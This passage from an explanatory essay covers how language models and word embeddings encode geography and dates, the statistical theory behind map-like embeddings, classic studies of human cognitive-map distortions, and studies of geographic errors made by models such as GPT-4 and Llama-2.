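To measure order within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The country-only predictor scores zero on this measure. Across all test places GloVe covers, the correlations were 0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude with GloVe, and 0.35 and 0.23 with Llama-2-7B. Llama-2's advantage is statistically reliable but weak. Replacing each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country discards all order within countries, yet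 raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

Another result in the same paper suggests that these correlations understate what the activations contain. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell to about 0.01 or less, as expected if the original probe relied on country membership. But the new probe ordered places within countries better than the old one, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. This is probably because nearly all the variation is between countries, so the old probe's weights mainly served to separate them, while the new probe could use only differences within countries. Also removing everything that static word vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B's activations therefore contain a moderate amount of information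 about position within countries, most of which cannot be linearly predicted from the averaged vectors of the words in the name.

Dates show a similar pattern, though the grouping means something different. A predictor given only the century in which a historical figure died scores an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and no representation produces a correlation above about 0.14 within centuries. Those correlations could hardly be higher when median errors are 84 years or more. But these historical figures span nearly 2,800 years, so a model that puts them in the right century, with the centuries in the right order, already has a coarse timeline. It is harder to tell whether the order of the centuries is in the activations or only in the probe.

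Barenholtz divided the figures into five blocks by year of death and predicted each block with a probe trained on the other four. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, against −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average date. On this test, the language models have a little date information that carries over to periods the probe wasn't trained on, which the static vectors lack.

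For places, every representation failed when the probe had to predict coordinates on a continent absent from its training data. R² was negative for both latitude and longitude: −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. For the Americas, the median longitude error with Llama-2-7B was 152 degrees, about the difference in longitude from Chicago east to Pakistan. Gurnee and Tegmark got much better results when they left out one country at a time, but the probe could still have used labels for larger regions, most of which disappear when a whole continent is left out.

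### Why co-occurrence has the shape of a map

Avery, Goldstone and Jones, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, call it surprising that models built from word statistics can reproduce maps at all, given that they have no perceptual contact with the world. Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let Pᵢ be the share of word i in a text, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that two nearby words are i and j. If words were scattered independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from that:

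Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Its entries lie between −2 and 2 and are close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). Two words that occur together three times as often as they would by chance have an entry of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Earlier work showed that Word2Vec-style training approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce this matrix. Co-occurrence therefore determines the vectors' positions relative to one another.

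Karkada and colleagues then assume that within a family of words, such as the months, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j, so January and February should be as strongly associated as November and December. In Wikipedia, the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance for both months and years. For years, the function is C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/σ), where Δx is the distance and σ sets how slowly the association fades. For months, it is the sum of that function over every trip around the calendar, because December is also next to January.

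A small example with four months and made-up values shows what follows:

| | January | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| April | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| July | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| October | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. The word vectors are built from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns that the matrix only rescales. For example, multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is the same pattern times 0.8. The matrix also multiplies (0, 1, 0, −1) by 0.8, and it multiplies (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0.4. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest factor, 2, but it has the same value for every month, so it does not distinguish them.

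The two strongest remaining patterns put January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), up to a common scale. These points lie on a circle in calendar order because the two patterns are the cosine and sine of the time of year. In general, a month at position x, with the whole year running from −1 to 1, has the coordinates a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx) and so on, where aₙ is proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)). The weights aₙ shrink as n grows, so the slowest waves contribute most.

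Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the months in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after filtering out most uses of "may" as a verb. The average association at each distance predicted the associations of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The median angle between neighbouring months on the main circle was 31 degrees, compared with 30 in a perfect calendar.

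Places and years don't wrap around in the same way, and cities are not evenly spaced, so the formulas change, but the strongest components should still be the slowest waves. Karkada and colleagues found such patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. These patterns resembled those from a simulation in which the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres.

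A linear probe can read a coordinate from waves because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)[sin(πx) − ½sin(2πx) + ⅓sin(3πx) − …]

and the probe only has to learn the weights of the sum. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components the probe uses. This would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed many components to predict accurate values.

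The theory also affects how to interpret the failure on missing continents. A linear probe can extrapolate to the Americas only if some feature of the activations changes with longitude there as it does elsewhere. If the activations contain waves, weights that combine them to give longitude across Europe, Africa and Asia can produce large errors in the Americas, particularly with noisy data. The failure is therefore good evidence against a single straight longitude scale in Llama-2-7B, but weaker evidence against a map in some other form.

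Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on lists such as "January, February, March" by setting the association between every pair of months to zero and recomputing the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, which are enough to place the months. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

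In the researchers' model of this effect, each word i has a preferred time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)], where g peaks at zero. If words depend on one another only through the season, the association between any two words depends only on the difference between their preferred times, a symmetry the researchers had to assume in the first part of the theory. They expect the same to hold for geography, but they ran the removal experiment only on months.

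### From the calendar to the night sky

Storan and colleagues extend the result to any symmetry that forms a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Shifting the calendar by a month is one such transformation. If co-occurrence stays the same under a group's transformations, the group determines which functions make up the embeddings, and the text determines only how strongly each one appears. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords occur together depends largely on their musical relation, not on the key. The theory then predicts that the chords form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The vectors they computed from the chorales matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.98.

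Their third case is closest to geography. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. For a sphere, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sines and cosines on a curved surface. Storan and colleagues found them in the expected order in five of the seven models they examined. The simplest harmonics are the x, y and z coordinates of a point. If how often place names on Earth occur together depended only on the distance between the places, those three coordinates would be among the strongest components, and a linear probe could read off a globe, as jacob_drori's did. Storan and colleagues did not test this for places on Earth, but such a dependence on distance would explain the globe without relying on country labels.

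Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in ordinary text. Vectors from four stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 words, had an average cosine of 0.55 with the stars' true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the average was 0.92. They simulated larger collections of guides with the same underlying statistics and estimated that matching the model would take 32 to 64 times as much text. The kind of text also mattered, because they found no relation between the stars' co-occurrence and their positions in 17 million words of Wikipedia.

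### Statistics that geography produces

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn a huge collection of superficial statistics or a coherent representation of the real world. On one reading of the baseline results, the statistics are enough. Fixed word associations support much of the decoding, and most of what Llama-2-7B adds is better sorting into countries and centuries. Richer associations should improve that sorting, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events. In line with the stargazing simulation, a more precise map could also simply reflect more text.

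On the other reading, the choice is a false one because location produces the statistics. People write about Copenhagen and Malmö together because a bridge connects them, and the bridge is there because they are close. In Karkada and colleagues' model, an underlying variable such as the time of year shapes the use of many words at once, and the embeddings recover that variable. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that word statistics in *The Lord of the Rings* give estimates of where places lie in Middle Earth. That map is fictional, but it still shaped the text. A system that compresses such text well will end up with internal relations that mirror those between the places, which is what Craik asked of a model.

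The two readings are largely compatible. The baseline shows that one can get a blurred map without a language model, and the theory explains why word statistics contain one. Neither implies that a language model's map is equally blurred. Llama-2-7B's typical error is less than a third of the article vectors', and averaged word vectors mostly don't account for how its activations order places within countries. Whether this is a finer version of the same associations or a different kind of structure remains open, and Barenholtz says the comparisons cannot fully separate the two.

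The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, and larger models may have finer order inside countries or do better on missing continents. The static baseline probably understates what word associations can do, because averaging ignores word order. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names and neighbours suggest. The study includes no causal tests, so it does not show which parts of Llama-2's map, if any, affect its answers.

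## What errors revealed about human mental maps

Psychologists who studied spatial memory in the 1970s had no activations to decode, so they worked from people's answers. Mistakes were more useful than correct answers, because almost any way of storing geography gives correct answers if the stored information is good enough. *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) describes psychologists as treating errors as clues to how a system normally works.

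Most people misplace Reno in the same direction, which suggests that mental maps are not simply copies of real maps with random errors. If the errors were random, about as many people would put Reno too far west as too far east.

### Reno and the invented maps

The Reno question comes from *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations* (Stevens and Coupe, 1978), whose title Fulman and colleagues later reused for their study of language models. Participants saw a circle with north marked at the top and drew a line to show the direction from one city to another. Their directions were reasonable on the whole, but most put Reno northeast of San Diego. They also tended to put Seattle southwest of Montreal, although it is northwest, and Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, although it is well to the south.

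Each of these answers would be right for the regions that contain the cities. Nevada is mostly east of California, and Canada is mostly north of the United States. Maine borders Canada, while Oregon has another state in between. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the relation between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit. For other pairs, they combine each place's position in its unit with the relation between the units. This saves a lot of memory. Fifty cities form 1,225 pairs, but if they belong to five states of ten cities each, a person needs only 225 relations within states and 10 between them. However, this method produces a hierarchical error whenever two cities are arranged differently from their states.

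Real cities are weak evidence for this model because other explanations fit the same answers. California's coast runs from northwest to southeast. Someone who remembers it as running north-south will place San Diego too far west, and so place Reno to its east. *Cognitive Maps*, a set of class notes, lists the Reno question as an example of this error. The two Portlands are ambiguous too. People who remember the Canadian border as straight would expect a city in a state that touches it to be north of a city in a state that doesn't, even if they don't use states as categories.

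Stevens and Coupe therefore taught new participants maps of invented places, varying the boundaries between regions but keeping the towns in the same positions. Suppose town A is slightly west of town B. A straight boundary between them puts A in the western region, but a winding boundary could put A in a region that lies mostly to the east, even though A is still west of B. People's judgements shifted towards the relation between the regions, as they had for Reno.

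The invented maps provide the causal evidence because only the boundary differs between versions. The towns are equally far apart and equally unfamiliar, and nobody has grown up hearing that one region is east of the other, so if the answers change, the boundary must have changed them. But the experiment doesn't show when this happens. People might misplace the towns while studying the map, or remember them correctly and consider the regions only when they answer. Tversky warned in a 1992 review that behaviour alone rarely distinguishes a distorted memory from biased processing of an accurate one.

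### What different formats predict

Errors can help choose between theories of how people store geography only if the theories predict different errors. These are the predictions of simple versions of three such theories:

| What people store | Typical errors | Effect of redrawing a boundary | Time needed to compare two cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A faded picture | Random, with no preferred direction | None | Longer for cities close together, in one state or two |
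| A list of separate facts | Gaps and guesses that don't form a pattern | None, unless a fact mentions the region | Depends on how well a person knows the fact |
| A hierarchy of regions | Towards the relation between the regions | Answers shift with the regions | Short for cities in different regions, whatever the distance |

The invented maps test the third column, and reaction times, which don't depend on anyone making a mistake, test the fourth. Tversky describes an experiment in which Maki (1981) timed people as they judged statements about the east-west positions of cities in North Dakota and Minnesota. When two cities were in the same state, people took longer the closer together the cities were, as they would if they were inspecting a picture. When the cities were in different states, people were generally fast, and distance made no difference.

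An earlier experiment by Stevens is even harder to reconcile with the idea of a mental picture. Judging whether Ohio or California is further west made people faster at then comparing Cleveland with San Francisco, which are in those states, but not Indianapolis with Reno, which are in neighbouring Indiana and Nevada. Hirtle and Jonides (1985), in *Evidence of hierarchies in cognitive maps*, point out that scanning a mental picture from Ohio to California should have made both comparisons easier.

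The results count against theories in which regions play no part, but they don't show that people store only a hierarchy. The distance effect within states suggests that people also have some finer information about where cities lie, and a person can know a few separate facts as well.

### Tilted coastlines and level continents

People can also misjudge directions between cities because they misremember where the regions are. In *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, Tversky (1981) gave Stanford students the compass task with cities on different continents. Rome is slightly north of Philadelphia, but 78% of the students drew it to the south and 10% to the north. The other 12% drew a level line, which Tversky didn't count for or against her hypothesis because people may draw one when they are unsure. Miami is slightly west of Lima, which is on the west coast of South America, but 86% put Miami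 to the east.

People remember two regions as more closely lined up than they are, a mistake Tversky called an alignment error. The regions can be side by side, like the United States and Europe, or one above the other, like North and South America. When 215 students had to choose between a correct world map and one altered to line up the Americas with Europe and Africa, 63% chose the altered map.

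In a rotation error, people remember a tilted feature as closer to north-south or east-west than it is. San Francisco Bay runs from northwest to southeast, so Oakland lies west of San Jose, yet 71% of the students put it to the east. Tversky also gave 60 students a cut-out of South America to stick inside a frame, and 75% set it more upright than it is. *Rotation, orientation and cognitive mapping* (1994) predicted a rotation error of 15 degrees counter-clockwise in judged directions to cities in Israel, and found it in two experiments.

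Tversky traced both errors to perception. A shape on a blank background is hard to keep in place, so people anchor it to a neighbouring shape or to the edges of the frame. In support of this, she found similar errors for meaningless shapes that students had studied for 15 seconds. On a scale from −4 (every shape distorted as predicted) to +4 (every shape distorted the opposite way), they averaged −2.05. Another group, whom she had warned about the errors and told to avoid them, averaged −1.97.

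She also found the errors in places that students knew from daily life. All 45 usable sketch maps of the Palo Alto area showed the main road into the university meeting another major road at a right angle, though the true angle is about 60 degrees.

### Latitudes that shift in groups

Friedman and Brown (2000), in *Reasoning About Geography*, doubted that people misplace whole continents or that perception causes the errors. They asked 60 students in Alberta to estimate the latitudes of 68 cities in North America, Europe and North Africa. The estimates fell into regional groups with gaps between them. Northern and central Europe formed one group, the Mediterranean another and North Africa a third, while North America split into Canada, the northern United States, the southern United States and Mexico. Most of the southward error was in the Mediterranean and North African groups. If the students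 had shifted Europe south as a whole, their estimates for all European cities would have been too low by similar amounts. The students placed Nice and Marseille, which are on the Mediterranean, in the same group as Paris, presumably because they thought of France as a northern country.

This offers a different explanation of Tversky's result for Rome. By Friedman and Brown's count, four of her five transatlantic pairs matched a city in the northern United States with one in southern Europe. When they repeated her compass task, they found the same error with such pairs, but not with two northern or two southern cities. Tversky's pairing of Seattle and Paris fits this account less well. Both cities are in the north of their continents, and Paris is north of Seattle, but 54% of her students put Paris to the south and only 20% put it to the north.

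Friedman and Brown think people reason their way to many of these estimates without using anything like a map. Someone might know that Greece is warm and that warm countries tend to be near the equator, and so put Athens at 15 degrees north, when it is at 38. Accurate but limited knowledge can therefore produce a badly wrong estimate.

Their second experiment tested the groups by changing what people believed. Sixty new students estimated latitudes for cities in Europe and Africa. On average, they placed the southern European cities at 14 degrees north, about the latitude of Senegal, when the true average was 42. Half then learned the latitudes of Athens and Lisbon (38 and 39 degrees north), and the other half learned those of Tunis and Algiers (both 37). All the students then estimated every city again.

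The two pairs of latitudes were almost identical but had different effects. Students who learned about Athens and Lisbon moved their estimates for southern Europe north by 15.6 degrees on average and those for Africa by only 4.8. Students who learned about Tunis and Algiers moved Africa by 12.6 degrees and southern Europe by 16.1, although nobody had told them anything about Europe. Friedman and Brown attribute the difference to the students' belief that Europe is north of Africa. Putting Athens at 38 degrees doesn't conflict with that belief, but putting Tunis at 37 while leaving Italy near 14 does, so the students who learned about Tunis had to move southern Europe as well.

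This is better evidence for groups than the gaps alone, because the groups predict which estimates will change when a person learns something new. The students also kept the regions in a consistent order, which a list of unrelated facts would not require. But their African estimates didn't become more accurate. The average error stayed at about 24 degrees, because they had little idea where in Africa most of the cities were.

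Perception and categories could both contribute to these errors. *How Do Regional Categories Affect the Potential for Rotation Distortion* (2013) found that regional categories change rotation errors when people judge directions between cities in different regions. It concludes that categories take priority when the conditions for both kinds of error are present.

### Neighbourhoods, and how small the errors can be

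People might rely on state and country borders only because they learn them at school, so Hirtle and Jonides looked for groups with no official borders among 32 landmarks in central Ann Arbor, Michigan. Six students who had lived there for at least two and a half years memorised the list and recalled it 14 times, mostly from different starting points. If a student kept naming certain landmarks together, Hirtle and Jonides treated them as a cluster. The river, the railway station, a bridge and the farmers' market often formed one. They worked out the clusters separately for each student, since a medical student, for example, may think of the area around the hospital differently from other people.

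When the students then estimated distances, they overestimated those between landmarks in different clusters relative to equal distances within a cluster. The same bias appeared in maps they drew and maps they built from wooden blocks. Repeated recall may have created the clusters, though most of the students produced similar ones six weeks later. *Subjective hierarchies in spatial memory* (McNamara, Hardy and Hirtle, 1989) applied the same kind of recall analysis to layouts with no physical or visible boundaries and again found hierarchies.

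The effect in Ann Arbor was small. The students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.80 with the true distances. Whether two landmarks shared a cluster explained only about one more percentage point of the variance in the estimates, and about three more points for the drawn and built maps. Friedman and Brown's students also ranked cities from north to south quite well in the first experiment, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each side of the Atlantic.

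The very high error rates for the pairs involving Reno and Rome understate how much geography people know. Researchers chose those pairs because the cities are close in longitude or latitude and the relative positions of their regions suggest the wrong answer. For most pairs, people who judge where cities are from the regions they belong to get the right answer.

People also rarely need an accurate overall map to find their way. Tversky's Stanford students no longer needed maps to get around Palo Alto. Most of their sketches had north towards the left and the university at the bottom, so a right turn on the street was also a right turn on the paper. A walker who remembers a 60-degree junction as a right angle can still take the correct road when they get there.

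### Angles that don't fit together

All these distortions could still come from one consistent but inaccurate mental map. To rule this out, researchers needed to find judgements that could not all fit on a single map.

Moar and Bower (1983) asked people about streets in Cambridge, England, that meet at irregular angles. People's estimates were closer to 90 degrees than the real angles were. This bias leads to a contradiction when three such streets form a triangle. Suppose each corner is 60 degrees and a person judges it a third of the way towards 90. The judged angles are 70 degrees each and add up to 210, but the angles of a flat triangle must add up to 180. If people move every angle a fraction k of the way towards 90, the total is 180 + 90k. No flat map, however stretched or bent, can contain a straight-sided triangle with those angles.

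Distance judgments can also conflict. In an experiment by Sadalla and colleagues, which Tversky describes, students judged an ordinary campus building to be closer to a famous landmark than the landmark was to the building. No map can fit both judgments, because a map has only one distance between two points. Tversky concluded in 1981 that cognitive maps "may be impossible figures", like drawings of staircases that climb forever, and her 1992 review ends with the same point.

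These results are evidence against the idea that people read distances and angles off a single accurate map. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people have a consistent map but answer questions about it in a biased way. If people remembered the correct angles but adjusted each one towards 90 degrees when asked, their answers would be just as impossible.

### A fuzzy memory and a good guess

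Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991) developed a theory of this kind. In their experiments, people saw a dot in a circle and then reported where it had been. No lines divided the circle, but people behaved as though a horizontal and a vertical line cut it into quarters, and they misplaced dots towards a central point in each quarter. The researchers explained this without assuming that the memory itself was distorted. They suggested that the memory is merely imprecise, and that people combine it with what they know about the category:

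estimate = (1 − k)m + kc

Here m is the remembered position, c is the centre of the category, and k, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight given to the category. People rely entirely on the remembered position when k is 0 and put everything at the centre of its category when k is 1.

San Diego is at 117.2 degrees west and Reno at 119.8, while the centres of California and Nevada are near 119.5 and 116.6. If a person remembers both cities' longitudes perfectly, the formula gives 117.2 + 2.3k for San Diego and 119.8 − 3.2k for Reno:

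| Weight on the state (k) | San Diego (°W) | Reno (°W) | Reno relative to San Diego |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 117.20 | 119.80 | 2.60° west |
| 0.25 | 117.78 | 119.00 | 1.23° west |
| 0.5 | 118.35 | 118.20 | 0.15° east |
| 0.75 | 118.93 | 117.40 | 1.53° east |
| 1 | 119.50 | 116.60 | 2.90° east |

The difference is 2.6 − 5.5k, so the east-west order reverses once k passes 0.47. Reno stays north of San Diego at every weight, because Nevada's centre is also north of California's. When k is above 0.47, the formula therefore places Reno northeast of San Diego, which is the mistake people make.

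A weight of one half may sound too high to be sensible, but it can be the best choice for someone with a vague memory. Let s be the typical error of the memory and d the typical distance of a city from the centre of its state. If the two are unrelated, the average squared error of the estimate is (1 − k)²s² + k²d², which is smallest when

k = s²/(s² + d²)

So k should be one half when the uncertainty in the memory equals the spread of the cities. If both are 2 degrees, for example, this weighting reduces the typical error across all cities from 2 degrees to about 1.4, even though the person gets Reno wrong.

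The formula also accounts for the Ann Arbor result. Two landmarks in the same cluster have the same c, so the estimated distance between them is only 1 − k times the remembered distance. When landmarks are in different clusters, the distance between the centres offsets some of this shrinkage. Estimates for poorly known places should be pulled hardest towards the centre, and Friedman and Brown's students did place African cities that span nearly 70 degrees of latitude within a range of about 40.

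The theory and Stevens and Coupe's model make different predictions for people who know the cities well. As memory improves, both s and k fall, so someone who often drives from San Diego to Reno should get the direction right. In Stevens and Coupe's model, knowing better where each city lies within its own state doesn't help if the person still compares only the states. The source of the mistake also differs between the two theories. In the table above, both longitudes in memory are exactly right, and the error arises only when the person combines them with the states.

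Sampaio and Wang (2018) describe an alternative to the weighted average, in which people discard any remembered position that falls outside the category's boundary. This also pulls estimates towards the middle of the category. Reno is only about 0.2 degrees from the California line, so people who remember its location vaguely and rule out everything in California will, on average, place it too far east. But San Diego is on the Pacific coast, and ruling out the ocean moves estimates of its position east too, so this mechanism does not necessarily reverse the two cities' east-west order.

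## What errors language models make about geography

Language models learn geography from text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's mistakes along with the facts. In the first direct test of this, *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, researchers at Heidelberg University put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. A typical question was "What is the intercardinal direction from San Diego, California to Reno, Nevada?", with northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest as the possible answers. The researchers asked each model every question ten times, resetting it each time. They told the models to give only the direction, so the models couldn't reason in writing before answering.

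In seven of the questions, the regions suggest a different answer from the cities, which invites a hierarchical or alignment error. GPT-4 got 33% of these right, compared with 86% of the other seven. GPT-3.5 scored 16% and 86%, and Llama-2 scored 7% and 89%. These are the numbers of correct answers out of ten for the seven harder questions:

| Question | Scored as correct | Most common mistake | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
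| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | Northeast | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland to Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
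| Monaco to Chicago | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 was the strongest model overall, but it usually made the common human mistake of placing Reno northeast of San Diego. GPT-3.5 usually got the direction right. The models' wrong answers were rarely far off. For example, nearly all the models knew that Toronto is east of Portland, Oregon, and were wrong only about whether it is north or south. GPT-4 gave the wrong direction even after printing the correct coordinates of both cities. The researchers concluded that the models could recall coordinates but didn't seem to use them to work out directions.

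In *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, the same team (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) then tested GPT-4 for three other kinds of error: proximity, rotation and alignment. They wrote four questions on each, two that invite the error and two easier ones for comparison. A proximity error means judging places in the same region to be closer together than they are, relative to places across a border. GPT-4 always answered that Pittsburgh is closer to Philadelphia than New Haven, Connecticut, is, although Pittsburgh is about 450 km away and New Haven about 250 km. When the choice was between Pittsburgh and Johnstown, both in Pennsylvania, GPT-4 always answered correctly.

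On the rotation questions, GPT-4 answered every time that San Diego is further west than Fresno, although San Diego is well to the east. Both cities are in California, so the mistake can't come from confusing cities with their states, but it could come from a rotation error about the coastline, as in the Reno question. GPT-4 was right only half the time on whether Los Angeles or San Francisco is further west, which was supposed to be one of the easier questions. On the alignment questions, it repeated its mistakes about Rome and Monaco but correctly gave northwest as the direction from Lisbon to New York and from Madrid to Boston.

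### How much fourteen questions can show

Fulman and colleagues say their companion study is not a statistically valid assessment, and the main study has similar limits. Repeating a question ten times shows how consistently a model answers it, but reveals little about how the model would do on a new pair of cities. GPT-4 was right all ten times or wrong all ten times on 12 of the 14 questions, so its 140 answers contain little more information than 14 would. If each question counts once, GPT-4 was mostly right on two of the seven harder questions and six of the seven others. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

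The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to regions. Directions close to due north, south, east or west are harder to classify, and the harder questions average 12 degrees from the nearest of these, compared with 19 for the others. Some questions may also be in the wrong set. GPT-4's only failure in the supposedly easy set was New York to Quito, for which it never gave the correct answer, southwest. It usually answered southeast, as one would expect if it relied on the positions of the continents, since South America lies mostly east of North America. GPT-3.5's only failure in that set was Havana to Philadelphia. Its usual mistake was northwest, the direction of most of the United States from Cuba.

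Moving these two questions to the other set would make the case for hierarchical errors look stronger, but it isn't fair to move questions after seeing the answers. A better test would use hundreds of pairs and a rule set in advance, such as comparing the centres of the two regions, to decide which pairs are likely to cause an error. It would also match the two sets for distance and angle.

### Two meanings of "direction"

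The more serious problem is that three of the answers scored as wrong can be right. "The direction from Portland to Toronto" could mean either the constant compass heading that leads there or the initial heading of the shortest route. The shortest route on a globe follows a great circle, which curves towards the pole between two northern cities at similar latitudes, so the two headings can fall on opposite sides of due east or due west.

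Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the latitudes of the start and the destination, and Δλ the difference in longitude, counted as positive towards the east. The great-circle heading at the start, clockwise from north, is

θ = atan2(sin Δλ cos φ₂, cos φ₁ sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

and the constant-compass heading is

θ = atan2(Δλ, ψ₂ − ψ₁), with ψ = ln tan(45° + φ/2) and Δλ in radians.

In both cases, atan2 takes an eastward part and a northward part and returns the angle. Portland is at 45.52 degrees north and Toronto at 43.65, with 43.29 degrees of longitude between them. The great-circle formula gives 0.496 for the eastward part and 0.108 for the northward part, so the route starts at 78 degrees, a little north of due east. The other formula gives 0.756 and −0.046, or 93 degrees, a little south of due east. Here are the results for six of the questions:

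| Question | Constant compass | Great circle | Models' usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portland to Toronto | 93° (southeast) | 78° (northeast) | Northeast |
| Rome to Philadelphia | 268° (southwest) | 301° (northwest) | Northwest |
| Monaco to Chicago | 268° (southwest) | 305° (northwest) | Northwest |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | 101° (southeast) | 96° (southeast) | Northeast |
| San Diego to Reno | 343° (northwest) | 343° (northwest) | Varies by model |
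| Lisbon to New York | 272° (northwest) | 294° (northwest) | Northwest |

The three questions that no model ever got right are the three where the definitions disagree, and the models' usual answer to each is correct along the great circle. I doubt that the models were computing great circles, since a habit of placing Canada north of the United States and Europe level with it would produce the same answers, but we can't tell from these questions which explanation is right. Without them, GPT-4's score on the questions that invite an error rises from 33% to 58%, while GPT-3.5 still scores only 28% and Llama-2 13%. The Portland example also becomes weaker evidence that GPT-4 ignored coordinates it had just printed.

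The headings for Reno agree to within a degree, so it doesn't have this problem. GPT-4's eight wrong answers on Reno were real mistakes, as were its nine on Tijuana and San Antonio.

The other three questions are easy to fix by swapping the start and the destination. A great circle between these cities starts out further north than the constant-compass route from either end, so the two definitions can disagree only when the destination is slightly south of the start. From Toronto, Portland is at 273 degrees by constant compass and 289 by great circle, both northwest. A model that places Toronto north of Portland would answer southwest, which is wrong under both definitions. Rome is northeast of Philadelphia under both definitions (88 and 56 degrees).

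### Drawing a map from a model's answers

Asking a model thousands of simple questions and plotting the answers shows more of its map than a few difficult pairs can. In 2025, Henry Bass asked models whether each point on a global grid of latitudes and longitudes was on land or water. According to the software developer Willison (2025), Bass compared the probabilities that a model gave to the words "Land" and "Water". For models that don't reveal their probabilities, Bass asked about each point four times.

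The smallest model in the Qwen 2.5 family, with 500 million weights, labelled every point as land. The version with 7 billion weights produced a few smooth blobs, roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are. Africa and South America emerged in larger versions, and the best large models, such as GPT-4.1 and the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights, produced sharp coastlines. A model that had only memorised the coordinates of towns should produce specks of land around those towns, so the blobs suggest that the small models learned a rough rule that covers the points in between.

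However, these maps also depend on how well a model handles numbers. One of the mid-sized Qwen maps showed a cross along points whose latitude and longitude were the same number, a pattern unrelated to where land is. A version of Qwen with extra training on computer code produced a much worse map than the ordinary version, although both started from the same base model. Many people who can sketch the continents would struggle to say whether 15 degrees south, 20 degrees west is in the sea. A poor map from this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has little geographic knowledge.

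Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, used a finer grid to test where models put internal borders. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which Austrian state each of 840 points belongs to, and took the most frequent of five answers. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%, but GPT-4o's map of the states was badly distorted. It correctly labelled only 47% of the points in the state of Salzburg. It labelled every point in neighbouring Tyrol correctly, but also assigned many points outside Tyrol to that state.

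Models may also place less well-known places too close to well-known ones. Abbasi and colleagues asked Gemini for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck 100 times. Its answers were within a few dozen metres of one another but on average 316 metres too far north. The researchers suggest that famous buildings to the north, such as the Golden Roof, pulled the estimates towards them. But with results for only one landmark, it is just as plausible that Gemini was repeating standard coordinates for the old town.

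Tests in the opposite direction, from coordinates to names, give broader evidence of such a pull. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked 14 models which city lies at given coordinates. Depending on the model, 59% to 97% of answers had the right country, but only 1% to 23% had the right city. The models often named a larger city nearby. For example, given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, in the same province but about 50 km away.

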